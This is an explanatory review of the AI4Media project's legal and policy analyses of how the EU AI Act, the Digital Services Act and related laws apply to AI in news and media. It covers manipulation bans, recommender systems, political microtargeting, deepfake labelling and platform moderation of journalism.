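# AI4Media's analyses of EU law on artificial intelligence in the media

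## What AI4Media was and how it analysed EU law

AI4Media was a research network that ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024. It built artificial intelligence tools for news, broadcasting, games and other media, and studied their social and legal consequences. The European Union funded it through Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, under a call for networks of AI excellence centres. According to CORDIS, the EU's public database of funded research, the consortium had 30 partners (9 universities, 9 research centres and 12 industrial partners) and 35 associate members. *AI4MEDIA*, the project page of the Swiss member institute Idiap, lists broadcasters such as Deutsche Welle and the Flemish VRT among the partners, along with Fraunhofer and IBM Ireland. The Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH), in Thessaloniki, coordinated the network.

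Most of AI4Media's work was engineering. *The AI4Media project* (Tsalakanidou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduced the network through seven industrial use cases, which ranged from combating disinformation to game design. The partners had produced more than 430 publications and over 110 pieces of open software by the end, according to the project's final report, CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy*. A handful of lawyers and social scientists worked on policy. While new EU laws were still changing, they tried to work out what those laws would require of media organisations and AI researchers, and to tell EU policymakers where the laws fell short.

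KU Leuven in Belgium led the legal analysis, through Noémie Krack, Lidia Dutkiewicz, Emine Ozge Yildirim and Aleksandra Kuczerawy. Anna Schjøtt Hansen and Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam studied the social, economic and political effects of media AI. CERTH contributed a technical roadmap and the survey that much of the later advice drew on.

### The policy reports and the laws behind them

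The series began in August 2021 with the 2021 policy overview, a survey of EU initiatives on AI. Dutkiewicz, Yildirim and Krack wrote it with Lucile Sassatelli of Université Côte d'Azur, according to AI4Media's *Overaching AI policy initiatives*. It covered ethics guidelines, intellectual property and liability, then the pending legislation and that legislation's likely effect on media applications. The two laws that matter most here, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), were then still proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The web edition, AI4Media's *The European AI Policy and Regulatory Landscape*, includes a warning that some of the initiatives have since changed.

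Much of that first analysis consisted of questions that the drafts left open. Dutkiewicz (2021), in *The use of AI in the media sector*, asked several, including whether the AI Act applied to non-commercial academic research and whether its rule on systems "intended to interact with natural persons" covered recommender systems (software that selects or ranks what each user is shown) or automated journalism. She also objected that the draft DSA gave only "vetted researchers", meaning university academics, access to platforms' data, which left out journalists and fact-checkers.

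Two reports followed within a week of each other in early 2022, neither of them mainly legal. Schjøtt Hansen, Helberger and colleagues (2022), in *Initial white paper on the social, economic, and political impact*, reviewed the academic and industry literature on AI at each stage of media work, from finding stories to searching archives. They identified six societal concerns, including bias, unequal access to AI and the independence of the media. They argued that regulation should give media organisations incentives to adopt responsible practices, whereas existing measures tended to focus on banning dangerous uses. The other report, *Roadmap on AI Technologies & Applications for the Media Industry* (Tsalakanidou, 2022), dated 4 March, was CERTH's overview of the technology. It included a chapter on EU regulation and a long analysis of the survey.

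AI4Media delivered its first full set of proposals, *Pilot Policy Recommendations for the use of AI in the Media Sector* (Krack, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022), on 15 September 2022. The paper sets out the problems facing media companies, those facing researchers and those facing both, and makes a recommendation to the EU for each group. It also considers whether the sector needed a common European code of conduct. The recommendations predate the adoption of three EU laws. Parliament and Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, had reached political agreement on the DSA but had not finished adopting it, and the AI Act was still under negotiation. The Commission proposed the European Media Freedom Act, the EU's law on media services, the next day.

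In *Final white paper on the social, economic, and political impact*, Schjøtt Hansen, Krack and colleagues (2023) took those proposals back to practitioners. The paper describes three workshops with industry and three on policy, and ends with six needs that cut across them, such as better transparency and less dependence on large technology companies. The authors delivered it on 26 December 2023, seventeen days after negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act. The last policy workshop took place in November, so all the participants were reacting to a law that was still being negotiated.

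The final recommendations, due at the end of August 2024, were the only ones in the series with a deadline after the AI Act became law. Dutkiewicz, Krack and Schjøtt Hansen presented them at an event in Brussels on 19 June 2024. According to AI4Media (2024), the day's main message was a request to enforce the new rules before adding more.

### How findings became recommendations

The recommendations rest on four kinds of input: desk research, two surveys, a stakeholder consultation and, after 2022, the workshops.

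CERTH opened the larger, anonymous survey on the project's website in December 2021. Tsalakanidou used two versions of the questionnaire, which drew 98 responses from AI researchers and 52 from people in or around the media. The 150 respondents worked in 26 countries, mostly European. They rated benefits, risks and obstacles on five-point scales and answered open questions about what they wanted regulators to do. A shorter survey went only to consortium members and drew 31 responses, 24 from researchers and 7 from media professionals (Krack, Schjøtt Hansen and Kuczerawy, 2023, *What Policies do you need to build a better future*).

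On 29 June 2022, the team consulted about 55 people in three separate sessions, one for media companies and their associations, one for civil society and academia, and one for policymakers, including national media authorities. The sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Each opened with a presentation of AI4Media's findings so far, and the team then used a few selected points to start a discussion.

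According to Krack and colleagues, drafting began with every partner in the policy group submitting challenges from its own field and ideas for solving them. KU Leuven merged the overlapping challenges and sorted the result into three categories: media companies, academia and researchers, and legal and societal challenges. Reviewers from two other partner organisations read the draft, and the whole consortium could comment on the categories and add to them. The first outline dates from 25 May 2022, a month before the consultation with outside stakeholders.

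At the 2023 workshops, the organisers put provocative statements in three corners of a room, one each for media, research and regulation, and participants moved between them and stuck up notes agreeing or disagreeing. Everyone then wrote down three wishes for future policy, and small groups sorted the wishes into themes and ranked them. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues chose their six needs based partly on expected impact on the industry and partly on how strongly and how often participants raised them.

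### What this evidence can support

This is a reasonable way to collect problems. A broadcaster's innovation team knows that its supplier won't explain how a tool was trained, and a lawyer reading the draft AI Act on her own might never find that out. A few well-informed people are enough for this purpose, and the mix of engineers, lawyers and journalists is a strength.

The survey is a poor way to measure how common the problems are. Of the 52 people on the media side, only about 28 (54%) worked in public service media or the media and entertainment industry. The others worked for regulators, NGOs, universities and similar bodies. A random sample of 52 would have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either side of a result near 50%. This sample was not random, and people who visit an AI project's website and fill in its questionnaire probably care more about AI than their colleagues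 do. Some of the percentages also represent very few people. Tsalakanidou calls it the "most amazing finding" that only 9% of those whose organisation had an AI strategy also had a clear framework for managing AI risks, but that 9% was two respondents.

The recommendations also report some survey results imprecisely. In their section on media companies, Krack and colleagues write that "most organisations" lack a clear AI strategy, citing 58%. That figure is a share of respondents, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can tell how many of them shared an employer. The same passage gives 17% as the share without an ethical framework and 19% as the share unaware of one, but Tsalakanidou reports those figures for AI researchers. The figures for media professionals were 25% and 17%, so the error understates the problem.

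Another weakness is that AI4Media often consulted its own members, who filled in the internal survey, proposed the challenges and reviewed the draft. The second of its three policy workshops was for consortium partners at their general assembly in Pisa in October 2023, and the third was with a research lab at the University of Amsterdam, where the white paper's lead author worked. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but the members' agreement adds little support to those that favour organisations like their own. In 2022, for example, the consortium, which was made up of research labs and media companies, concluded that the EU should fund clusters of such organisations.

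These problems affect the legal interpretations less. Whether a newspaper's recommender system falls under an article of a law depends on that article's wording, and anyone can check the answer against the text if they use the right version.

### The AI Act's four levels of risk

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. The Commission describes it as a scheme with four levels, which fits the text well, although the text doesn't number them.

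At the top are practices that the Act prohibits outright. They include social scoring and the use of subliminal or manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Below these come high-risk systems, which are legal but heavily regulated. Some are safety components of products such as machinery or medical devices; others appear on a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. Their providers, the companies that develop them or put their name on them, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the rules before selling it. Deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority, have a shorter set of duties. (The 2021 draft called them "users", and so do the earlier AI4Media reports.)

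The third level imposes transparency duties: people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. A deepfake is an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that would falsely appear authentic. A system subject to these duties can also be high-risk. The lowest level covers everything else, such as spam filters, and the Act adds almost nothing to existing law for these systems.

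During the negotiations, the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. These rules apply to a model however it is later used, and providers of the most capable models have extra duties. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include these rules, so the 2021 policy overview could not have analysed them.

### The Digital Services Act's layers of duties

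The DSA, Regulation 2022/2065, covers companies that carry or store what other people put online. It keeps an older EU principle that a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, so long as it acts quickly once it knows. It also adds duties in four layers. A company in one layer must also meet the duties of every layer above it in this table.

| Layer | Examples | Main duties added |
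|---|---|---|
| Intermediary service | Internet access providers, domain name registrars | Contact points; clear terms of use, applied with regard to fundamental rights; yearly reports on content moderation |
| Hosting service | Web hosts, cloud storage | A way to report illegal content; reasons for users whose content the host removes or restricts |
| Online platform | Social networks, app stores, marketplaces | Complaint handling; access to out-of-court dispute settlement; disclosure of the main parameters of recommender systems |
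| Very large online platform or search engine | Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Yearly assessment of systemic risks, and measures against them; independent audits; a recommender option without profiling; data access for vetted researchers |

Small and micro enterprises are exempt from most of the platform duties. The Commission directly supervises the top layer of platforms, and Dutkiewicz's complaint about data access applies only to that layer. Whether a platform uses AI makes little difference to these rules. For example, it must give a user reasons for a removal whether a person or a classifier made the decision.

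### From proposal to application

An EU regulation usually becomes binding in stages, sometimes long after it is adopted. The AI Act dates below come from the 2024 text.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 15 December 2020 | 21 April 2021 |
| Political agreement | 23 April 2022 | 9 December 2023 |
| Adoption | 19 October 2022 | 13 June 2024 |
| Entry into force | 16 November 2022 | 1 August 2024 |
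| First main duties apply | Late August 2023, for the first very large platforms | 2 February 2025, for prohibited practices |
| General application | 17 February 2024 | 2 August 2026 |

The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Under the 2024 text, its rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. For the AI Act, it proposed delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The 2024 text alone is therefore not a reliable guide to the high-risk rules in force in December 2026, and a media organisation that thinks it has a high-risk system should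 check the consolidated version of the Act.

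## Which media uses of AI the AI Act and the Digital Services Act cover

A newspaper might use AI to write match reports, moderate comments and choose which stories each reader sees. Krack, Dutkiewicz and Yildirim (2022), in *EU policy & regulatory initiatives and their impact on future AI research*, found that the 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt specifically with only two media uses, chatbots and deepfakes. They often couldn't tell whether the draft covered other uses in the sector, because that depended on general phrases such as "subliminal techniques".

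Helberger and Diakopoulos, in *The European AI Act and How It Matters for Research into AI* (2023), also expected most uses of AI in journalism to fall entirely outside the draft AI Act. Helberger worked on AI4Media too, so this is not fully independent support. *Governing artificial intelligence in the media and communications sector* similarly concludes that AI policy in general rarely went beyond content moderation and disinformation.

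### What counts as "media"

The 2022 pilot recommendations also address the older question of whether social networks should count as media. Social networks call themselves technology companies that merely carry their users' content, which keeps them outside most media law, but they also select and rank news much as an editor does. Krack and colleagues cite the legal scholar Koltay, who argues that media regulation may apply to these companies if their work resembles editing. Without taking a side, they asked the EU to consider whether platforms should count as media, with the legal privileges of the press, and whether the European Media Freedom Act should contain a general definition.

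The 2024 version of the European Media Freedom Act defines a media service as one whose main purpose, or the main purpose of a separable section of it, is to provide programmes or press publications to the public under the provider's editorial responsibility. Editorial responsibility means effective control over what the service selects and how it organises it. A newspaper's website qualifies, but Instagram's feed generally doesn't, because users decide what to post and Meta ranks it. Part of a social network could also be a media service, such as a news tab that the network's staff curate.

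This seems a sensible place to draw the line. If a platform had a publisher's responsibility for every post, it would have to check posts in advance and would probably delete a lot of lawful speech to be safe. The DSA instead regulates ranking directly, whether or not people call it editing. The definition also has less legal effect than the debate suggests, because a company's status as "media" doesn't determine whether its AI is high-risk under the AI Act or which layer of the DSA applies to it.

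### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the prohibited practices. The 2021 draft banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also banned systems that exploited a group's vulnerability due to age or disability, if they had the same purpose and were likely to cause the same harm.

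Krack and colleagues thought this ban too narrow. The words "in order to" required intent, so the ban would miss systems that manipulate people as a by-product, which in their view included targeted advertising. It would also miss influence that people notice but can't easily resist. On this point they drew on the scholars Bublitz and Douglas, who argued that AI can weaken people's rational control over their thoughts and behaviour, for example through microtargeted advertising or misplaced trust in a recommender system. The Commission had said that other laws covered manipulation that Article 5 didn't, but Krack and colleagues replied that none of those laws contained explicit provisions on manipulation.

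AI4Media's analyses were right about intent, but their claim about other laws goes too far. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the EU's audiovisual media directive already banned subliminal techniques in commercial communications. Consumer law also bans misleading and aggressive selling. The gap was in political persuasion, which those rules mostly don't cover.

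AI4Media's proposed remedy is also vague. The formal recommendation is to "revise the wording of Art. 5", with no replacement text. Elsewhere, AI4Media suggests that systems might be high-risk if they substantially influence people by bypassing or weakening rational control. But a film trailer with swelling music arguably does that, as does much charity fundraising, so a developer would struggle to tell whether a system was high-risk before selling it.

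They also wanted legislation to define the right to freedom of thought, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects absolutely. Courts can't weigh an absolute right against other interests, so a broad definition could make ordinary campaigning unlawful. A narrow definition might avoid this, but they didn't propose one.

The legislators widened the ban in the adopted Article 5, which also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and applies whether distorting behaviour is the objective or the effect. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities now extends to people in a specific social or economic situation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim of both bans as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which is close to what AI4Media wanted. However, the harm must now be "significant", and a recital (an explanatory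 paragraph in the preamble) adds that common and legitimate advertising is not in itself manipulative.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also accept AI-personalised advertising as long as it complies with Article 5, data protection law, consumer law and the DSA, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

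### A recommender that harms teenagers

Krack and colleagues asked whether Article 5 of the AI Act could apply to Instagram, given the harm to teenagers' self-image. Under the 2021 draft, a regulator would have had to show that Meta intended to distort teenagers' behaviour, and Meta could have argued that it was only trying to show them posts they would like.

Under the adopted text the effect is enough, but the case is still hard to make. The recommender would have to exploit a vulnerability that comes with age, not just have young users, and it would have to change their behaviour materially in a way that leads to significant harm. A system that detected which girls were anxious about their weight, and fed them dieting videos because they kept watching, would be a strong candidate. A general feed that leaves some teenagers feeling worse probably wouldn't be. The guidelines offer little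 help here because one of their examples of a system unlikely to cause significant harm is roughly the opposite case, a music recommender that avoids depressive songs.

Social media recommenders are not high-risk under either version. In the roadmap, Krack and colleagues already thought that recommenders for shopping, dating and entertainment were unlikely to qualify. Parliament voted in June 2023 to add recommenders used by very large social media platforms to Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, but the final text does not include them.

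The draft AI Act left it unclear whether the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applied to recommender systems. The adopted Article 50(1) covers only systems that interact "directly" with people. A recommender system sorts posts and doesn't converse with anyone, so the duty most likely doesn't apply to it.

The DSA matters far more in this case. It requires platforms to protect minors, and it requires the largest ones to assess risks to users' mental well-being. In May 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against Meta over the possible addictive effects of Facebook and Instagram on children. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its recommender, breached the DSA.

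### Political microtargeting

Microtargeting means using data about people to decide who sees which message. Krack and colleagues proposed banning it in politics, whether or not the data was personal, and suggested that the ban also cover "second-hand manipulation" by people who are not politicians. They argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals useful rights but doesn't deal adequately with targeted political advertising.

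The proposal does not define microtargeting. Read literally, a ban that covers non-personal data might stop a party from advertising its farm policy in a farming region. The ban would also hurt small parties that can't afford to advertise to everyone. The part about non-politicians could restrict citizens who simply argue for a candidate.

In November 2021, the Commission proposed banning the use of sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, to target political advertising unless the people targeted gave explicit consent. Krack and colleagues reported the objection that users of a dominant platform have little real choice about consenting.

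Regulation 2024/900, the adopted law on political advertising, falls between the two. Online political advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling with sensitive data is now unlawful even with consent. Targeting without personal data remains legal. The Commission had wanted the law ready for the 2024 European elections, but most of it applied only from October 2025. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU around that time, blaming the new rules. The result on their services is closer to AI4Media's ban than the law requires.

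The 2021 draft of the AI Act did not treat political targeting as high-risk, but the adopted Annex III includes AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or people's voting behaviour. Software that picks voters and tailors messages to them fits that description. The entry excludes systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools for planning a campaign's logistics.

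Helberger (2024), in *Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, argues for reading that exclusion narrowly, because a system that advises a campaign to spread fear can do great damage even though it works out of public view. She also thinks the entry is vague enough to include recommenders that show political content based on users' profiles, and even data journalism about elections. This second reading seems too broad. Under the Act, a system's purpose is what its provider specifies in instructions and sales material, and few providers will market a news recommender as a way to swing votes.

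High-risk status wouldn't make the targeting illegal. The system's developer would have to check the quality of its data, among other duties. A party using the system would have to follow the instructions, train the people who oversee it and report malfunctions. The digital omnibus affects when these duties begin. The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI applies to a chatbot that canvasses voters, but not to an ordinary political advert.

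### Automated news writing and other newsroom tools

"Robot journalism" usually means software that turns data, such as match results, into articles. Dutkiewicz asked in 2021 whether such software counted as interacting with people. Under the AI Act's adopted wording it almost certainly doesn't, since the software doesn't reply to readers. A chatbot that answers readers' questions from a newspaper's archive does count, and its provider must make sure readers know it is an AI system. A separate rule covers the labelling of AI-written articles.

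Automated writing is not a prohibited practice or a high-risk use in itself. However, at every level of risk, the 2024 text requires organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Helberger takes this to include the legal and ethical implications as well as the technology. In a survey that her university ran with the Associated Press, one in five respondents said they needed training to use generative AI more responsibly. One respondent pointed out that training takes time away from journalism at a small organisation.

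AlgoSoc's *The EU AI Act and its Implications for the Media Sector* (2024) reports a panel at which Diakopoulos was struck that the EU had not classed media AI as high-risk, given how generative AI can contribute to misinformation. Agnes Stenbom, speaking from an industry perspective, wanted room to experiment without a heavy administrative burden. According to Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues, participants in AI4Media's 2023 workshops found a blanket high-risk label too simplistic, though the media professionals among them wanted strong rules to protect media independence. The workshop participants have the better case, because Diakopoulos's worry is mostly about people who set out to deceive, and more paperwork for newsrooms is unlikely to stop them.

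Annex III of the AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, although Helberger calls election influence the only such use in the media sector. This answers another of Dutkiewicz's questions, about software that measures how viewers feel. The adopted definition covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, so it includes a system that infers emotions from a test audience's faces but not sentiment analysis of written comments. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt.

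Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that sort people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. Helberger notes that this could affect how archives automatically tag old footage. The ban has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired images, but she finds it unclear whether the exception extends beyond law enforcement.

### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms' AI

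The DSA raised fewer questions for AI4Media than the AI Act did, because even the 2020 draft explicitly covered moderation and recommender systems. In the roadmap, Krack and colleagues go through the DSA's duties one by one.

A platform must explain its moderation tools, including any algorithms, in its terms. When it confirms receipt of a report about a video, it must disclose any automated processing. If it removes the video, it must tell the uploader why and whether software was involved in the decision. If the uploader complains, the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint.

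Users must be able to see who is behind an advert and the main criteria for showing it to them. A very large platform must also keep a public repository of its adverts. Its yearly risk assessment must consider the effects of its moderation, recommender and advertising systems. The draft also contained the duties on recommenders and data access.

All these duties survived, but the article numbers in AI4Media's reports are out of date.

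| Duty | 2020 draft | Adopted DSA | Notable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain moderation in the terms of use | Article 12 | Article 14 | Names media freedom among the rights platforms must consider |
| Process reports of illegal content | Article 14 | Article 16 | Little change |
| Give reasons for removals | Article 15 | Article 17 | Also covers demotion |
| Human involvement in complaints | Article 17 | Article 20 | Qualified staff must supervise decisions |
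| Information shown with adverts | Article 24 | Article 26 | Bans targeting by profiling with sensitive data |
| Yearly risk assessment | Article 26 | Article 34 | Risks to minors count without intentional manipulation of the service |
| Explain recommender criteria | Article 29 | Article 27 | Extends to smaller online platforms |
| Recommender option without profiling | Article 29 | Article 38 | Also covers very large search engines |
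| Public advertising repository | Article 30 | Article 39 | Users can search by several criteria |
| Data access | Article 31 | Article 40 | Adds a route to public data for non-profit bodies |

Several of these changes resemble amendments that Parliament adopted in January 2022. In *Future legislation and regulation*, Krack, Dutkiewicz and Yildirim (2022) recorded Parliament's demands for wider recommender transparency, limits on advertising that uses sensitive data, and data access for non-profit organisations. Parliament also wanted to ban "dark patterns", interface designs that trick or pressure people into choices. Article 25 of the adopted Digital Services Act bans them on online platforms, so AI4Media's question whether the AI Act covers them matters less than it did in 2021.

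To get vetted access to platform data under the DSA, researchers must belong to a research organisation. Non-profit groups can now request publicly accessible data, but a freelance journalist working alone still has no clear way to get access, so Dutkiewicz's complaint still partly holds. The Commission set out the detailed procedures for vetted access only in July 2025, in a delegated act (a supplementary Commission regulation) summarised in the European Office of Cyprus's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*. The act took effect that October, almost five years after the Commission proposed the DSA. In December, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) still called for standard ways to share data and clear vetting procedures.

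But serious enforcement has begun. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists the first major fine, binding commitments from platforms and new guidelines on minors among the developments of 2025. X was fined €120 million, partly for the state of its advertising repository and for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. Recommender systems have also become a central concern. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* reports that both companies and civil society groups warn that these systems can promote harmful content because it increases engagement. Outsiders still find it hard to check whether platforms' countermeasures work. In March 2026 the DSA Observatory reported that transparency gaps were complicating attempts to evaluate them in recent elections.

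### The media exemption

In 2016 Facebook deleted a Norwegian writer's post that included the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, and then deleted the picture from the newspaper *Aftenposten*'s page. Cases like this prompted a proposal during the DSA negotiations to stop platforms from interfering with content for which a media organisation already has editorial responsibility.

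Krack and colleagues set out the arguments for and against the exemption. The European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, argued that platforms were arbitrarily deleting lawful journalism. Broadcasters already answer to national regulators, and the Union saw no justification for "a second, parallel system of regulation" run by private companies. EU DisinfoLab, a group that researches disinformation, published an appeal in which fact-checkers and other experts opposed the exemption. They warned that platforms would be unable to delete, demote or even label a press publication's false or hateful posts. It was also unclear who would qualify, since terms such as "press publication" were not clearly defined.

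That last problem is serious because a propaganda outlet can call itself a newspaper. But the broadcasters also had a point, because a correction after three days is not much use for news. At AI4Media's later workshops, Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues asked participants whether platforms should remove editorial content only if it was illegal. Media professionals stressed the need for healthy debate, and all three groups said it was difficult to define "illegal" and other problematic content.

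AI4Media asked the EU to clarify how platforms should treat lawful content under a publisher's editorial control, but it did not endorse the exemption. The adopted DSA gives media organisations the same complaint rights as every other user and no special procedure.

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, gives media organisations limited protection when very large platforms moderate their content. To qualify, an organisation must declare to the platform that it is editorially independent, is subject to recognised regulation or self-regulation, and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* connects the last condition with the AI Act's exception for AI-written text. If the platform accepts the declaration and later wants to remove or demote the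 organisation's content for breaking its terms, it must first give reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply, but it can still go ahead afterwards.

Article 18 delays removal but does not prevent it. Platforms can skip the delay when they act against illegal content, to protect minors, or to reduce a systemic risk under the DSA. The third exception could be very wide, because a platform may well treat disinformation as a systemic risk. Labels also seem to fall outside the procedure, because they neither remove a post nor restrict its visibility. This addresses part of the fact-checkers' objection.

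If Facebook deleted the Vietnam photograph today, *Aftenposten* could probably claim its 24 hours, though Facebook might argue that its rule on images of naked children exists to protect minors. The writer who first posted the photograph could use only the ordinary complaint procedure, because the post came from a personal account.

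## Deepfakes, generative AI and copyright

The 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt with deepfakes in one short paragraph, Article 52(3). It required the "user" of an AI system to disclose that an image, recording or video was artificial if it appreciably resembled existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The rule did not cover text. It also did not cover people who used AI for a personal, non-professional activity, because the draft did not count them as users. The paragraph exempted uses that the law authorised to detect, prevent, investigate and prosecute crimes, and uses necessary for freedom of expression or of the arts and sciences.

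Krack, Dutkiewicz and Yildirim (2022), in *Roadmap on AI Technologies & Applications for the Media Industry*, argued that these limits removed much of the rule's value, because many malicious deepfakes could fall under at least one of them. They were also concerned that researchers might invoke the freedom of the sciences to treat labelling as optional.

AI4Media's account of the private-use exclusion is right in substance, although the definition it puts in quotation marks rewords the Commission's. Its summary of the other exceptions leaves out two conditions. The Commission's text limited the crime exception to uses "authorised by law", and it made the free expression exception subject to "appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties". The use also had to be "necessary" for free expression, which someone who forged a confession to ruin an opponent would have struggled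 to show. These exceptions were therefore narrower than AI4Media suggested, though the private-use exclusion had no such conditions.

AI4Media also wanted labels to survive copying and editing, and wanted the law to specify what people must disclose, when and how. The draft had no rules on any of this. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations: Who, What, When, Where, Why, How* (El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues, 2024), which Helberger co-wrote, addresses the same gaps.

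### One fabricated video under both versions

Under the draft, a private person who made a deepfake for fun, such as a realistic video of a politician confessing to a bribe she never took, could post it online without labelling it. The adopted rule, Article 50(4), does not require that person to label it either. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the exclusion for personal use covers individuals who spread their deepfakes on social media, and the guidelines set no limit on audience size. The exclusion does not apply if the person regularly earns money from the activity or acts for a professional organisation, so a paid influencer would have to label the video.

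This is the largest gap that AI4Media found, and the Commission's guidelines may have made it larger than necessary. The AI Act excludes only "purely personal" activity. Data protection law has a similar exclusion, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that it doesn't cover publishing information about people on the open internet. The Court could read the AI Act the same way, because the guidelines don't bind it.

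Under the draft AI Act, a satirical broadcaster could probably have left a deepfake unlabelled. Article 50(4) of the final Act imposes a lighter disclosure duty if the deepfake is part of an "evidently" satirical, artistic or similar work. The broadcaster must then disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the opening credits. If viewers might take the deepfake for news, the ordinary labelling rule applies. A broadcaster that only transmits someone else's video is not a deployer and has no duty under Article 50.

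A campaign firm would have been a "user" under the draft, but it could have argued that political speech deserved the free-expression exception. The adopted Act has no such general exception. The firm must label the video clearly, no later than when each viewer first sees it. A candidate who hired the firm does not have to label it, unless the candidate also decided whether and how to use AI.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000, which some campaigns might be willing to pay.

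The Commission also interprets the definition of a deepfake broadly. The maker need not intend to deceive, and "existing" persons include people who could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented politician would therefore need a label. This policy is sensible because videos of invented people can also mislead voters, but it relies on a very loose reading of "existing".

### When someone removes the label

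Someone might crop the label out of the campaign firm's properly labelled video and repost it. If they used ordinary editing software, Article 50 doesn't apply to them, because they didn't generate or manipulate anything with AI. A professional who re-edited the video with an AI tool would normally have a new duty to label the result.

The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve labels, but the AI Act doesn't require them to. The DSA may require it in some cases. Its list of measures for very large platforms that have to reduce systemic risks includes prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, whatever software was used to make them.

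Companies can also sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote. Deployers who sign it must put an icon with the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, where people will notice it without clicking. The label normally has to be part of the content itself. In a video, it appears at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that clips and screenshots are more likely to include it. A determined person can still crop out an icon in the corner. Audio deepfakes begin with a spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound.

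Article 50(2) separately requires providers of generative tools to mark images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read, using methods that are robust "as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input are exempt. The duty applies even when a private individual uses the tool, so it partly makes up for the exclusion of personal use.

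Under the code, most audio, images and video need both digitally signed metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The watermark matters because, as AlgoSoc warns, image and video editors may alter or remove metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

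Providers that sign must also offer a tool, usually free, that looks for the marks to check whether content came from their system. The experts thought forensic methods, which look for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. The bribery video might therefore escape detection if it was made with software that adds no marks. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* that experts were concerned technical gaps and the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

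Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but it did not delay deployers' labelling duties. Deepfakes made before August don't need labels. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the code on 10 June. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show authorities in some other way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's.

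### AI-written articles and what readers want

*AI and Media* (Dutkiewicz, Krack and colleagues, 2024) lists summarising documents, simplifying text and drafting headlines among the uses of generative AI in newsrooms. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, as adopted, requires deployers to label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

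The European Commission expects that review to deal with the substance of the text and to include fact-checking. A spell-check or an editorial policy alone is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies. So a local newspaper that automatically publishes AI summaries of council decisions must label them, even if its editor approved the software. The newspaper can omit the label if the editor properly checks each summary.

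Deepfakes have no equivalent exception. The guidelines treat a podcast that clones its presenters' voices as a deepfake, so a newspaper might have to label a cloned voice reading an article but not the article itself.

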